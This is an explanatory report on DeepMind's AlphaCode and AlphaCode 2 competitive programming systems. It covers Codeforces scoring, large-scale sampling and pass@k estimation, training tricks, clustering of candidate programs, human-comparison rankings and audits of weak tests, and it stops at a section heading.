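# AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2: DeepMind's Competitive Programming Systems, 2022 to 2023

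## What a programming contest asks, and what AI could do before AlphaCode

DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, published AlphaCode in 2022 and AlphaCode 2 in 2023. Both systems solve problems from programming contests. For each problem, they generate up to a million candidate programs and submit at most ten. DeepMind estimated that AlphaCode ranked near the median contestant on Codeforces, a website that holds regular programming contests, and that AlphaCode 2 beat about 85% of contestants there.

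Before 2022, language models could write code, but mostly short pieces. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) introduced AlphaCode in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*. They point out that in most earlier tests, the task description more or less spelled out what the code had to do, so writing it was close to translation. A contest problem describes the required answer and leaves the method to the contestant. Contest authors also write new problems each time, which makes it hard to succeed by remembering an old solution. Thousands of people attempt the same problems under the same rules.

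### How a contest works

A Codeforces contest usually lasts two to three hours. The default rules posted by Mike Mirzayanov, the site's founder, set two hours and five problems, though organisers often change both. All contestants see the problems at the same time. Each problem statement describes the task, often through a short story, then specifies the exact input and output formats and gives a few example tests, which are sample inputs with their correct outputs.

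The contestant writes a complete program and uploads it. A server runs the program on hidden tests, a larger set of inputs that contestants cannot see during the contest. Each test has time and memory limits. There is no partial credit, so the submission fails if the program gives a wrong answer or runs too long on even one test. The contestant learns that it failed but not necessarily why.

Speed and accuracy both count. In the site's standard format each problem starts with a fixed number of points and loses value every minute. The Codeforces user djm03178 gives the formula in a tutorial. For a problem worth x points at the start, in a contest of d minutes, a contestant who solves it in minute t after w wrong submissions earns

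max(0.3x, x − ⌊120·x·t / (250·d)⌋ − 50w)

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. Take a problem worth 1,250 points in a contest of 150 minutes. It loses four points a minute, so a contestant who solves it after half an hour, with one failed attempt along the way, gets 1,250 − 120 − 50 = 1,080. However late the solution, it still earns at least 30% of the starting value. Some contests use a simpler rule, which ranks people by the number of problems solved and breaks ties by time, with ten minutes added for each wrong submission on a problem that the contestant eventually solves.

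During a contest in the standard format, the server runs only some of the hidden tests, called "pretests". It runs the full set after the contest ends, so a program that passed the pretests can still fail.

Codeforces gives each contestant a rating much like the Elo rating in chess. It rises when they finish higher than their rating predicted and falls when they finish lower. Ratings also sort contestants into divisions. Division 2 contests are easier than division 1 contests, and "1+2" contests are open to both. awoo (2023) announced a typical division 2 round, which had six or seven problems in two hours and counted towards the ratings of people below 2100. Problems have difficulty ratings on the same scale, from about 800 for the easiest to 3500.

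### A worked example: Backspace

Li and colleagues illustrate the task with "Backspace", a Codeforces problem rated 1500, which they describe as medium difficulty. It was the fourth of nine problems in a two-and-a-half-hour Div. 1 + Div. 2 contest that Harbour.Space University sponsored on 22 July 2021.

The problem gives two strings of letters, s and t. Someone types s from left to right, but may press the Backspace key in place of any letter. Backspace deletes the last letter on the screen, or does nothing if the screen is empty. The task is to determine whether the typist can end up with t.

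If s is "ababa" and t is "ba", the answer is yes. Pressing Backspace in place of the first "a" does nothing, and typing the next two letters puts "ba" on the screen. Pressing Backspace in place of the second "b" then deletes the "a" just typed, and typing the last "a" makes the screen read "ba" again.

Pressing Backspace replaces typing a letter, so the typist loses both that letter and the one before it. A hasty reader might check only whether the letters of t appear in s in the right order, and would then get the second example in the statement wrong. In that example, s is again "ababa" and the target is "bb". Both letters appear in order, but the answer is no because the single "a" between them can't be removed without losing a "b".

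The obvious method is to try every possibility, but it is too slow for long strings. Each letter of s offers two choices, type it or press Backspace, so "ababa" has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 possibilities, which a computer can check almost instantly. A string of fifty letters has about a million billion, which would take thirteen days to check at a billion a second. The problem allows strings of 100,000 letters and sets a time limit of two seconds.

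A fast method compares the strings from the end. If the last letters match, it crosses off both and moves one step left. If they differ, the typist must press Backspace in place of the last letter of s, which also deletes the letter before it, so the method crosses off two letters of s and compares again. The answer is yes if every letter of t finds a match before s runs out. For "ababa" and "ba", the final "a" matches, then the "b" before it matches, and t is finished. The typist can replace the three letters left at the front with Backspaces, which do nothing on an empty screen. (The example above reaches "ba" by a different route, which is also valid.) For "bb", the final "a" does not match "b", so the method crosses off "ba", leaving "aba". The last letter again fails to match, and crossing off another pair leaves only "a", so the answer is no.

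It is safe to accept the first match that turns up, as a contestant proved in the comments under the contest announcement. Suppose some valid solution passes over a matching letter and uses the same letter further left. Skipped letters go in pairs, so the two places are an even distance apart. The typist could have kept the first match and deleted the other one along with the letters in between, again in pairs, and nothing further left would change. The method therefore never has to backtrack, and it needs at most one step per letter. Li and colleagues print a short Python program by AlphaCode that works this way, reversing both strings and dropping two letters at each mismatch.

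Backspace also shows that a program can pass the example tests and still be wrong. One commenter assumed that the typist may stop before the end of s, which would let "aba" become "ab", when the correct answer is no. A program with this mistake can still get all four printed examples right, and the commenter's program also passed the pretests. Other contestants complained that the pretests were weak.

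### Why a model might need a million tries

A language model produces a program one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a symbol, and AlphaCode's vocabulary has 8,000 of them. Given the problem statement and the code so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the code and repeats until it draws one that marks the end of the program.

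Because the draws are random, a second run on the same problem usually gives a different program. On Backspace, one run might start by reversing the strings and another might start a loop from the front, and the rest of each program depends on the code already written. Each finished program is called a sample. Raising a setting called temperature makes the software pick unlikely tokens more often. At a low temperature, it nearly always picks the most likely token.

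*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) measured how much repeated sampling helps. The model, OpenAI's Codex, was a version of GPT trained further on public code, and its descendants powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. On 164 short Python exercises, the largest Codex, with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), solved 28.8% with a single sample. With 100 samples per exercise, it produced at least one correct solution for about 70%. The best temperature depended on the number of samples. For one smaller model it was 0.2 with a single sample and 0.8 with a hundred, because a higher temperature makes the samples more varied, which helps when only one has to be right.

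Two measures of success follow from this, and both are solve rates, meaning percentages of problems solved.

- **pass@k** is the solve rate when the system generates k samples and may submit all of them.
- **10@k** is the solve rate when the system generates k samples but may submit only ten. It must choose them using what a contestant can see, such as the example tests.

The 10@k measure is closer than pass@k to a real contest, where contestants lose points for wrong submissions. A system's 10@k score can never exceed its pass@k score, which is what it would get if it chose its submissions with perfect knowledge of the hidden tests.

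For a single problem, pass@k has a simple formula. If each sample has a chance p of being correct, it fails with chance 1 − p, and k independent samples all fail with chance (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one is correct is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose p, the chance that a single sample is correct, is one in 100,000. A few samples would almost certainly all fail, making the problem look hopeless. A thousand samples give about a 1% chance of at least one correct program, a hundred thousand give 63%, and a million give over 99.9%.

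Only about ten programs in that million will be correct, however, so a contest entrant who submitted ten of them at random would have about a one in ten thousand chance of including a correct one. A system therefore has to choose well among the programs it generates, and AlphaCode's designers put much of their effort into that choice.

The score on a whole benchmark changes less dramatically than the curve for one problem. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) explains that the overall score averages many such curves, each with its own p. Easy problems reach 100% after a few samples, while a problem for which p is zero is never solved.

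Researchers do not know p and have to estimate it, which takes some care. Chen and colleagues generate n samples for a problem, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that k samples picked from the n would include at least one of the c:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If 2 samples out of 200 are correct, this formula gives 75% for k = 100. Putting p = 2/200 into the simpler formula gives 63%, and estimates made this way are too low on average.

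### The starting point in 2021

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, collected 10,000 problems from Codeforces and similar sites and sorted them into three levels. Introductory problems, such as counting the vowels in a string, need no complicated algorithm. Interview problems are like those companies give job applicants. Competition problems match the level of the hardest school and university contests. Half of the problems are for training and half for testing. The test half includes 1,000 competition problems, and none of the models the researchers tried, including GPT-3, solved any of them.

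Codex did slightly better a few months later. With five attempts per problem, it solved 0.09% of competition-level problems. Chen and colleagues then generated 1,000 samples per problem, discarded those that failed the example tests and submitted five of the rest, which raised the solve rate to 3.08%. Submitting all 1,000 would have given 3.23%, so filtering kept nearly all the benefit of the extra samples. Many other programs gave correct answers but ran too slowly. Without the time limit, the filtered solve rate would have been 5.53%.

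Li and colleagues later ran a small AlphaCode, with about one billion parameters, on the same benchmark.

| System | Samples per problem | Submitted | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 5 | 5 | 5.50% | 0.80% | 0.00% |
| Codex 12B | 5 | 5 | 9.65% | 0.51% | 0.09% |
| Codex 12B | 1,000 | 5 | 24.52% | 3.23% | 3.08% |
| AlphaCode 1B | 1,000 | 5 | 14.36% | 5.63% | 4.58% |
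| AlphaCode 1B | 50,000 | 5 | 20.36% | 9.66% | 7.75% |

With equal numbers of samples, the small AlphaCode beat a Codex model about twelve times its size on the two harder levels but clearly lost on the easiest. With fifty times as many samples, its score on competition problems rose from 4.58% to 7.75%. The comparison with Codex was uneven because DeepMind had fine-tuned AlphaCode (trained it further) on the APPS training problems, while Codex had no such training and was given only one example in its prompt to show the format. But AlphaCode was also at a disadvantage, because gaps in the APPS data forced DeepMind to leave out parts of its method.

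All of these percentages are probably too high, because some APPS problems have so few tests that wrong programs pass. Li and colleagues checked by hand one accepted program for each of 50 problems their model had supposedly solved, and judged 60% of the programs wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues had put the rate of such errors below 1%. They found that 8 of 12 accepted programs on problems with only two tests were wrong, but divided the 8 by the 886 two-test problems that the model had not really solved. As a share of accepted programs, their error rate is about 67%, no better than the 60% that Li and colleagues found.

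In 2021 the state of the art was a solve rate of 3%, and AlphaCode started from that level. Scores have since risen, and *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks*, a 2025 survey, lists a method using GPT-4 at 23.3% on the competition level.

DeepMind announced AlphaCode on 2 February 2022 in *Competitive programming with AlphaCode*. The preprint appeared the same month, and *Science* published the paper on 8 December 2022. AlphaCode 2 followed in December 2023.

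## How the two systems turned a problem into ten submissions

Li and colleagues built AlphaCode to generate a very large number of samples efficiently and then discard nearly all of them. They trained models of five sizes, from 300 million to 41 billion parameters, first on general code and then on contest solutions.

DeepMind tested most design choices with the one-billion-parameter (1B) model on 117 validation problems kept out of training. Each problem accounts for almost one percentage point, so differences of a point or less mean little.

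### Pre-training on GitHub

The first stage of training used 715 GB of public code from GitHub in twelve programming languages, about 40% of it C++. The researchers cut each file at a random point, gave the model the first part and trained it to write the rest. To see how much this helped, they also ran the usual contest training from other starting points.

| Pre-training data | 10@1k | 10@10k | 10@100k |
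|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, all languages | 12.4% | 17.3% | 21.5% |
| MassiveText | 9.7% | 16.1% | 21.2% |
| GitHub, Python only | 5.8% | 11.1% | 15.5% |
| None | 4.5% | 7.0% | 10.5% |

Pre-training doubled the solve rate at 100,000 samples, but the evidence for using GitHub in particular is weaker. A model pre-trained on MassiveText, a DeepMind collection of mostly ordinary prose with some code, had a solve rate 2.7 points below the GitHub model's at 1,000 samples but only 0.3 points below at 100,000, a difference of less than one problem. The Python-only model was also at a disadvantage because it trained on and wrote only Python in the later stages too.

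### Fine-tuning on contest solutions

For the second stage, DeepMind assembled CodeContests, a dataset with 13,328 training problems. Each problem has an average of about 920 human submissions in C++, Python and Java, nearly two-thirds of them wrong. Because the dataset has around twelve million programs but few distinct problems, a large model can easily overfit, fitting the training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. Li and colleagues made several changes to the usual training to address this.

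One change, called tempering, applies the temperature setting during training as well as sampling. A model gives each possible next token a score z, and the software converts scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Ordinary training uses a temperature of T = 1. If two tokens have scores one point apart, the better one gets a probability of 73%. Li and colleagues trained AlphaCode with T = 0.2, which multiplies every gap by five, so the same pair gets 99.3% and 0.7%. The model can then fit the training data with only small gaps between scores. They sampled at T = 0.25, which raises the weaker token's probability to 1.8% and makes the samples a little more varied than the training distribution.

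Training also used incorrect submissions. A line above each problem statement labeled the program that followed as correct or incorrect. At contest time, the label was always "correct". This let the model learn from millions of failed programs without copying their mistakes.

The last change to the training objective was GOLD, a method that Richard Yuanzhe Pang and He He had devised for tasks such as summarisation and translation. Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, observed that standard training rewards recall: the model must give some probability to every human example, including odd ones. A contest rewards precision, because one correct program is enough and nobody cares whether the model could also have written the other nine hundred. GOLD therefore gives more weight to tokens that the model already finds likely. In AlphaCode's version, a token with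 probability P gets the weight

max(√P, 0.05)

where ordinary training gives every token a weight of 1. A token with probability 0.81 counts 0.9, and one with probability 0.01 counts 0.1. The floor of 0.05 stops the weight of unlikely tokens from vanishing, which makes training more stable.

A model trained like this can do worse on the usual measure but produce better output. Pang and He's models gave much lower probability to unseen human text than ordinary models did, yet their outputs scored higher. Li and colleagues saw something similar in an early training run. After about 50,000 steps, the error on validation solutions began to rise, which is normally a sign of overfitting, but the solve rate kept improving. They guessed that the model was shifting probability from unusual solutions to typical ones.

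### Writing a million programs

A million samples are of little use if they are all minor variations on one idea, so AlphaCode generated half of its samples in Python and half in C++. For each sample, it also put a random difficulty rating and random topic tags, such as "greedy" or "number theory", above the problem statement. It could not use the real ratings and tags because Codeforces adds them only after a contest.

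The tags changed what the model wrote. In one validation problem, the task is to find two different numbers that leave the same remainder when they divide a given prime number P. With the tag "brute force", 9 of 2,048 samples were correct, compared with 29 for "number theory", which also led to more programs that printed the answer directly instead of searching for it. Across all validation problems, though, using the true tags gave no advantage. With 1,024 samples, the 1B model solved 13.5% of problems with new random tags for every sample, 13.3% with the true tags, and 11.9% with one random set reused for the whole problem, so varying the tags seems to have mattered more than choosing accurate ones.

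DeepMind designed AlphaCode's architecture with sampling speed in mind. Most language models are "decoder-only", which means a single network handles both the prompt and the output. AlphaCode instead has a small encoder that reads the problem statement and a much deeper decoder that writes the program. It also uses multi-query attention, which saves memory by sharing some of the stored information about earlier tokens between parts of the network. Memory is the main bottleneck in sampling. The table gives the speeds on a TPU, Google's own AI chip, with the last column calculated by division.

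| 1B model | Samples per TPU-second | 10@10k | Time for a million samples on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode | 4.74 | 17.3% | 2.4 days |
| Decoder-only | 1.23 | 18.5% | 9.4 days |
| Standard attention | 0.37 | 17.0% | 31 days |

The decoder-only model scored slightly higher than AlphaCode with the same number of samples. But AlphaCode could draw almost four times as many samples in the same time. At the rate its scores were rising with more samples, that would add about two and a half points, twice the decoder-only model's lead.

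### From a million to ten

AlphaCode first ran every program on the example tests and dropped those that failed. For the 41B model, an average of 0.73% of samples passed, or about 7,300 out of a million. On problems that the model eventually solved, about 14,700 passed, but on 8% of problems none did.

Thousands of programs were still left for ten submissions, and many did the same thing in slightly different code. To find the duplicates, Li and colleagues trained a second model to write new test inputs from a problem statement. AlphaCode ran up to 8,192 of the surviving programs on 50 such inputs and clustered together those whose outputs all matched. This doesn't require knowing the correct outputs. In the Backspace problem, an input of "aba" and "ab" would put the faulty program that lets the typist stop early in a different cluster from the correct ones.

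AlphaCode then submitted one program from each cluster, from largest to smallest, until it had submitted ten. If there were fewer than ten clusters, it started again from the largest. Li and colleagues found that this order worked best, perhaps because correct programs tend to produce the same outputs, while programs can be wrong in many ways.

DeepMind started from a plain 1B-parameter model and added the components one at a time to see what each contributed. In this table, "hidden-word training" means also training the encoder to fill in missing pieces of its input text.

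| Components so far | 10@1k | 10@100k | 10@1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 6.7% | 15.2% | 19.6% |
| + hidden-word training | 6.6% | 17.0% | 20.7% |
| + tempering | 7.7% | 18.7% | 21.9% |
| + random tags and ratings | 6.8% | 19.3% | 22.4% |
| + correct/incorrect labels | 10.6% | 20.2% | 23.2% |
| + GOLD | 12.4% | 21.5% | 24.2% |
| + clustering | 12.2% | 24.1% | 28.4% |

At 100,000 samples, the solve rate rose from 15.2% to 24.1% as components were added, and no single component explains most of that gain. Some individual gains are too small to trust, such as the 0.6 points from random tags at 100,000 samples, which is well within the margin of error. Clustering made no difference at a thousand samples, when only a handful of programs pass the example tests, but added over four points at a million. Because the components were added in a fixed order, the table can't show what each would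 have added alone.

### Why each gain costs ten times more

The 41B model with clustering solved the following shares of the validation problems.

| Samples per problem | Solve rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21.0% | |
| 10,000 | 26.2% | 5.2 points |
| 100,000 | 31.8% | 5.6 points |
| 1,000,000 | 34.2% | 2.4 points |

Li and colleagues describe this growth as log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in samples adds a roughly constant number of points, though the gains shrink somewhat at the end. On a chart whose horizontal axis goes up in powers of ten, it looks like a straight line. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that such lines make the results look better than they are, because steady progress along them requires exponentially more compute. Going from 100,000 to a million samples meant generating 900,000 more programs for each of 117 problems, and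 it solved about three more of them.

The solve rate grows slowly with the number of samples because it averages over problems that differ widely in the chance that a single sample is correct. If that chance is one in a hundred for one problem, one in ten thousand for a second and one in a million for a third, a hundred samples per problem will probably solve the first and almost certainly neither of the others. The expected solve rate is then 21%. It rises to 55% with ten thousand samples and 88% with a million, because each hundredfold increase makes one more problem likely to be solved.

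Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out the general condition. Suppose that near p = 0 the density of problems is proportional to p^(b−1), for some positive number b. Then for large k

−log(pass@k) ≈ constant × k^(−b)

and the reverse also holds under mild assumptions: a curve of this shape requires that kind of pile-up of very hard problems. With b = 0.3, ten times as many samples only halve the left-hand side, which for high solve rates is close to the share of problems still unsolved. They checked this on 128 mathematics problems with the Pythia family of small open models. Failure fell exponentially on each problem and much more slowly on average. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) adds that a small exponent gives almost exactly the log-linear climb that researchers observe.

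This is less reliable for predicting what even more samples would do, because a researcher who draws n samples per problem can't tell a problem with p far below 1/n from one that the model will never solve. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) therefore treats the pile-up of hard problems as a modelling assumption rather than a finding. The flattening of AlphaCode's solve rate at a million samples could mean that it was running out of solvable problems, or that choosing ten submissions was getting harder.

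Some models gain nothing from repeated sampling. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested several open models on CodeContests. Google's Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. Every Pythia model stayed at zero, probably because they were trained on less code.

Better models gain more from extra samples, according to Li and colleagues. Without clustering, each tenfold increase between a thousand and a million samples added an average of 3.9 points for the 1B model, 4.4 for the 9B and 5.0 for the 41B. The faster gain is valuable because scores rise with the logarithm of the number of samples, so a model with a small lead in points needs many times fewer samples to reach the same score. Each sample from a larger model takes more computing power, but when enough was available, the larger models still scored higher.

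Brown and colleagues instead found that models within a family have S-shaped curves with similar slopes, shifted sideways. Both findings can be true. If a better model raises p by about the same factor on every problem, its whole curve shifts left. The lower half of an S gets steeper as it rises, so the model that is further along it also improves faster.

### Finding a correct program and choosing it

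AlphaCode's score when it could submit every sample (pass@k) stayed well above its score with ten submissions (10@k), even with filtering and clustering. Extra samples can produce correct programs for problems where they are rare, but those programs are hard to select. If ten programs in a million are correct and 7,300 pass the example tests, picking ten of the 7,300 at random would include a correct one about 1.4% of the time. Clustering helps little here because a group of ten correct programs is unlikely to be among the ten largest.

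Drawing more samples does not lower the share of wrong programs among those that pass the filter. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, filtered solutions to short Python exercises with the exercises' original tests, then checked the programs that passed against a much larger set of tests. Weaker models had a higher share of wrong programs among those that passed. For some models, even unlimited sampling could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. The problem is less severe for AlphaCode because only one of its ten submissions needs to be correct.

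Li and colleagues reported that both training and sampling took hundreds of petaFLOPS-days, where one petaFLOPS-day is a million billion operations a second for a day. To simulate a contest, they assumed 7,500 TPUs running throughout, or about 15,000 chip-hours for a two-hour round.

### What AlphaCode 2 changed

AlphaCode 2 kept AlphaCode's sequence of sampling, filtering and clustering but replaced the models. Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a system built on Gemini Pro, a general-purpose language model that the company released the same month as the report.

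| | AlphaCode | AlphaCode 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Purpose-built, up to 41B parameters | Gemini Pro, size undisclosed |
| Contest training data | 13,328 problems, about 12 million submissions | About 15,000 problems, 30 million submissions |
| Languages sampled | Python and C++ | C++ |
| Samples per problem | Up to a million | Up to a million |
| Average left after example tests | About 7,300 (41B model) | About 50,000 |
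| Choice within a cluster | No scoring | Highest score from a second Gemini model |

Google DeepMind fine-tuned Gemini Pro twice with GOLD, first on the enlarged CodeContests and then briefly on a smaller "higher-quality" dataset. It varied the training settings to produce a family of models. For variety, it divided the million samples evenly among these models and gave each sample a random temperature. The team dropped Python because the C++ programs were better.

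About 5% of AlphaCode 2's samples passed the example tests, compared with less than 1% of AlphaCode's. AlphaCode 2 clustered the programs that passed and kept the ten largest clusters. In the only new step, a second fine-tuned Gemini Pro scored each program between 0 and 1 for how likely it was to be correct, and the system submitted the highest-scoring program from each cluster.

With a million samples, AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of the problems in twelve recent contests, compared with 25% for the original. It needed only about 100 samples to match the original's result with a million, which Google DeepMind describes as over 10,000 times more sample efficient. With so few samples, almost no selection is needed. If 5% of a hundred samples survive filtering, five programs remain for ten permitted submissions. Most of the improvement at this sample size must therefore come from the models that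 write the code.

The slope, however, was almost the same for both systems. AlphaCode 2 rose from about 25% with 100 samples to 43% with a million, or 4.5 points for each tenfold increase. AlphaCode averaged 4.4 points on its validation problems. The comparison is rough because the problems differ, but it is more consistent with Brown and colleagues' description of curves that shift sideways than with the idea that better models have steeper curves.

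AlphaCode 2's sample efficiency does not show that it used less computing overall, because a sample from Gemini Pro may have taken far more computing than one from AlphaCode. The seven-page report does not give the model's size, the computing used, the number of models in the family or the contents of the higher-quality dataset. It also includes no ablation, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the scoring model, the extra data or Gemini itself contributed. *Gemini* (2023), the longer report on the base model, confirms that Gemini Pro was used both to write programs and to score them, but does not fill these gaps. Google DeepMind conceded that the system "remains too costly to operate at scale" and that it depended heavily on being able to filter out bad programs.

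OpenAI later used much of the same method. Its *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, a system for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. The system generated 10,000 samples for each part of a problem, clustered them by their outputs and ranked them with a learned score. The 50 submissions it chose per problem earned 213 points, against an average of 156 for 50 random ones. With 10,000 submissions allowed, it scored 362, just enough for a gold medal, so selecting submissions was still the weak point. OpenAI's next model, o3, scored 396 on the same problems without clustering. It often wrote a slow but simple program to check its fast one, and OpenAI simply submitted the 50 samples out of 1,024 that had used the most computing.

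Clustering has remained useful for models that anyone can download. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) combined large-scale sampling with clustering and ranking, and reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b.

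## How the systems were ranked against people, and how far to trust the rankings

Human contestants lose points for slow and wrong submissions, so a system's solve rate alone is not enough to rank it against them. To estimate AlphaCode's ranking, Li and colleagues used all ten Codeforces contests held between 1 and 28 December 2021 that had more than 5,000 participants. They simulated AlphaCode's entry after the contests had ended and submitted its programs to Codeforces, whose hidden tests determined which were correct. They then calculated where AlphaCode's score would have placed it on the official scoreboard.

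The submission times were hypothetical. In a two-hour contest, AlphaCode submitted one program per problem by minute 12, five more by minute 60 and the rest by minute 108. It submitted sooner if enough samples had passed the example tests, and each round of clustering added two minutes.

On average, 54.3% of contestants did better than AlphaCode, which puts it at about the 46th percentile. That share would have been 48.4% with no time penalty and 77.2% with the largest possible penalty. The estimate is closer to the no-penalty figure because people, like AlphaCode, tend to solve easy problems early.

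### How much one wrong submission can matter

Results varied widely between contests. In AlphaCode's best contest, only 20.9% of contestants did better, although it solved just two problems, rated 800 and 1100. It solved both on the first attempt, in 14 minutes. In its worst contest, 73.9% did better, and it solved one problem, rated 900, after an hour and two or three failed attempts.

Li and colleagues ran the evaluation three times. They lacked the resources to generate new samples, so they reshuffled the old ones and repeated the clustering with different test inputs, which still changed the rankings a great deal. In one contest, AlphaCode solved the same single problem in all three runs, but 91.2% of contestants did better than it in the first run, when it needed ten minutes and made four wrong submissions, compared with 47.2% in the second, when it succeeded at once. When many people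 solve the same one or two problems, penalties largely determine their ranking.

| Contestants who did better | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most ten submissions per problem | 60.3% | 50.8% | 51.9% | 54.3% |
| No limit | not tracked | 49.5% | 48.2% | 48.8% |

Removing the submission limit improved AlphaCode's average ranking by only two or three points in the second and third runs, from about 51.4% to 48.8%. The gain looks like more than five points when the 48.8% is compared with the average for all runs with the limit, which includes the first and worst run. Without the limit, AlphaCode averaged 28.8 submissions per solved problem, compared with 2.4 with it, and took 360 to solve one problem rated 900.

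Across all runs, with or without the submission limit, AlphaCode solved 23 different problems, 16 of them rated 1000 or lower. The hardest was rated 1800, but AlphaCode solved it only after 91 wrong submissions. The hardest problem it solved within the limit was rated 1700.

AlphaCode also had a small advantage over human contestants. Some problems accept several correct answers, and the example output in the statement may be an unusual one. For these problems, Li and colleagues replaced the example output with the answer that most human solutions gave, so the filter discarded fewer correct programs. This affected about five of the problems that AlphaCode solved.

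### Why 1238 was both average and in the top 28%

Li and colleagues also estimated a contest rating for AlphaCode by applying their own copy of the Codeforces formula, which reproduced real users' ratings to within 15 points, to its results. The estimated rating was 1238, which placed AlphaCode above 72% of users who had entered at least one contest in the previous six months.

AlphaCode could be in the top 28% of users and still finish near the middle of a typical contest because the rating comparison counts each user once, while contest rankings count users each time they enter. Li and colleagues suggest that stronger users enter more often. If the 28% of users above AlphaCode entered three times as often as the 72% below it, they would fill 84 of every 156 places, or 54% of the field, which is almost exactly the observed figure.

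Both percentages are rankings against contest entrants, who have chosen to practise a particular kind of puzzle. Most programmers never enter these contests, so the rankings don't show how the systems compare with programmers in general.

### Did AlphaCode copy its answers?

A ranking means little if the model had already seen the solutions. Li and colleagues guarded against this mainly by splitting the data by date. All training data was public by 14 July 2021, the validation problems appeared between then and 20 September, and the test problems came later. To see whether the split mattered, they tried one solution from each training problem on all the validation problems. These programs solved 4.1% of the validation problems under a random split and none under the split by date.

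AlphaCode could still have pieced together answers from long passages of old code. To check, Li and colleagues took 50 C++ and 50 Python solutions by the model and measured the longest stretch of text each shared with the training data, then did the same for human solutions. The model's matches were slightly longer on average, but very long ones were rarer. Less than 1% of its solutions shared more than 600 characters with the contest training data, against about 3% of human ones. Most of the shared text was routine code for reading input. Matching exact text would miss a copied method with renamed variables, but Li and colleagues also examined 50 of the model's solutions piece by piece and found no copied core logic.

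*An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI* (Lertbanjongngam, Chinthanet and colleagues, 2022), a study by an outside team, compared 44 AlphaCode programs with 31,736 human solutions to the same problems. It measured similarity as the share of three-token sequences that two programs have in common. The closest human match to each AlphaCode program scored 0.56 on average in C++ and 0.50 in Python. Four programs matched a human one exactly, all on problems rated 800. These exact matches are weak evidence of copying, because the problems were newer than the training data and short programs for easy tasks are often alike.

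Li and colleagues also changed the statements of selected problems to test whether the one-billion-parameter model was using them. A model that reproduced memorised solutions to familiar problems should keep solving the original problem even when the statement describes a different one.

| Statement given to the model | Samples that solve the original problem |
|---|---|
| Original | 17.1% |
| More verbose | 19.4% |
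| Algorithm described in words | 19.7% |
| A related but different task | 3.2% |
| The opposite task | 0.1% |
| Essential information missing | 0.03% |

The model's solutions depended on the problem statement. A related test showed how much the model struggled to find the idea behind a problem. In "Mocha and Math", the contestant must shrink the largest number in a list by repeatedly applying a given operation. The contestant has to realize that the best result is the bitwise AND of the whole list, a standard operation that compares numbers digit by digit in binary. When the statement described the task as computing this AND, the share of correct samples rose from 12% to 56%.

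### Wrong programs that passed the tests

The contest rankings used the Codeforces judge, but the solve rates on validation problems came from the CodeContests dataset, whose tests were incomplete. Codeforces does not display tests longer than about 400 characters in full, so the dataset lacked many of the large inputs that expose slow programs. Li and colleagues made new tests by altering existing inputs, for example by changing numbers or swapping letters. They kept a new input only if 30 correct human programs all gave the same output. They also dropped validation and test problems that still had too few tests.

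DeepMind's researchers then read one accepted program from the one-billion-parameter model for each of 50 problems. Of the programs that passed the original tests, 62% were wrong, compared with 4% for the new tests. That 4% is only two programs, so the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%. Slow programs remained a bigger problem, and the share of accepted programs that were either wrong or too slow fell only from 88% to 46%.

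On the validation set, the 41B model appeared to solve 32% of problems rated 3200 or higher but only 17% of the easier ones rated 1200 to 1500. Li and colleagues attribute this to slow programs being accepted and to the small number of problems, only eight in the top group. If 46% of the 41B model's accepted solutions were also wrong or slow, its best validation score of 34.2% would fall to about 18%. The tests can also reject correct solutions, which offsets some of this error, because about a quarter of validation problems have several correct answers and the tests accept only one.

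Later audits found both kinds of error across the whole dataset. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, found that only 67.1% of the generated tests satisfied the constraints in the problem statement. They also ran the tests on 1.72 million human submissions with known verdicts, covering about 10,000 problems. On more than 4,000 of those problems, the tests rejected almost every correct program. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeContests-O*, found the tests more accurate on about 11 million submissions, accepting 85% of correct programs and rejecting 82% of wrong ones. They had first removed supposedly correct programs that failed the example tests, which may explain part of the difference.

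The 18% in this audit by Cai and colleagues is the share of wrong programs that the tests accepted, while DeepMind's 4% is the share of accepted programs that were wrong, so the two figures are compatible. DeepMind's figure also comes from the validation problems, which have more than twice as many generated tests as the training problems.

Contest sites also misjudge some programs. *Codehacks* (2025) describes an earlier study of 939 CodeContests problems from the Japanese site AtCoder, in which extra random tests found wrong programs among the accepted ones for 43.1% of the problems. *CodeHacker* (2026) reports that even the improved CodeContests+ tests disagreed with the recorded verdict in about 6,000 cases.

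### AlphaCode 2 at the 85th percentile

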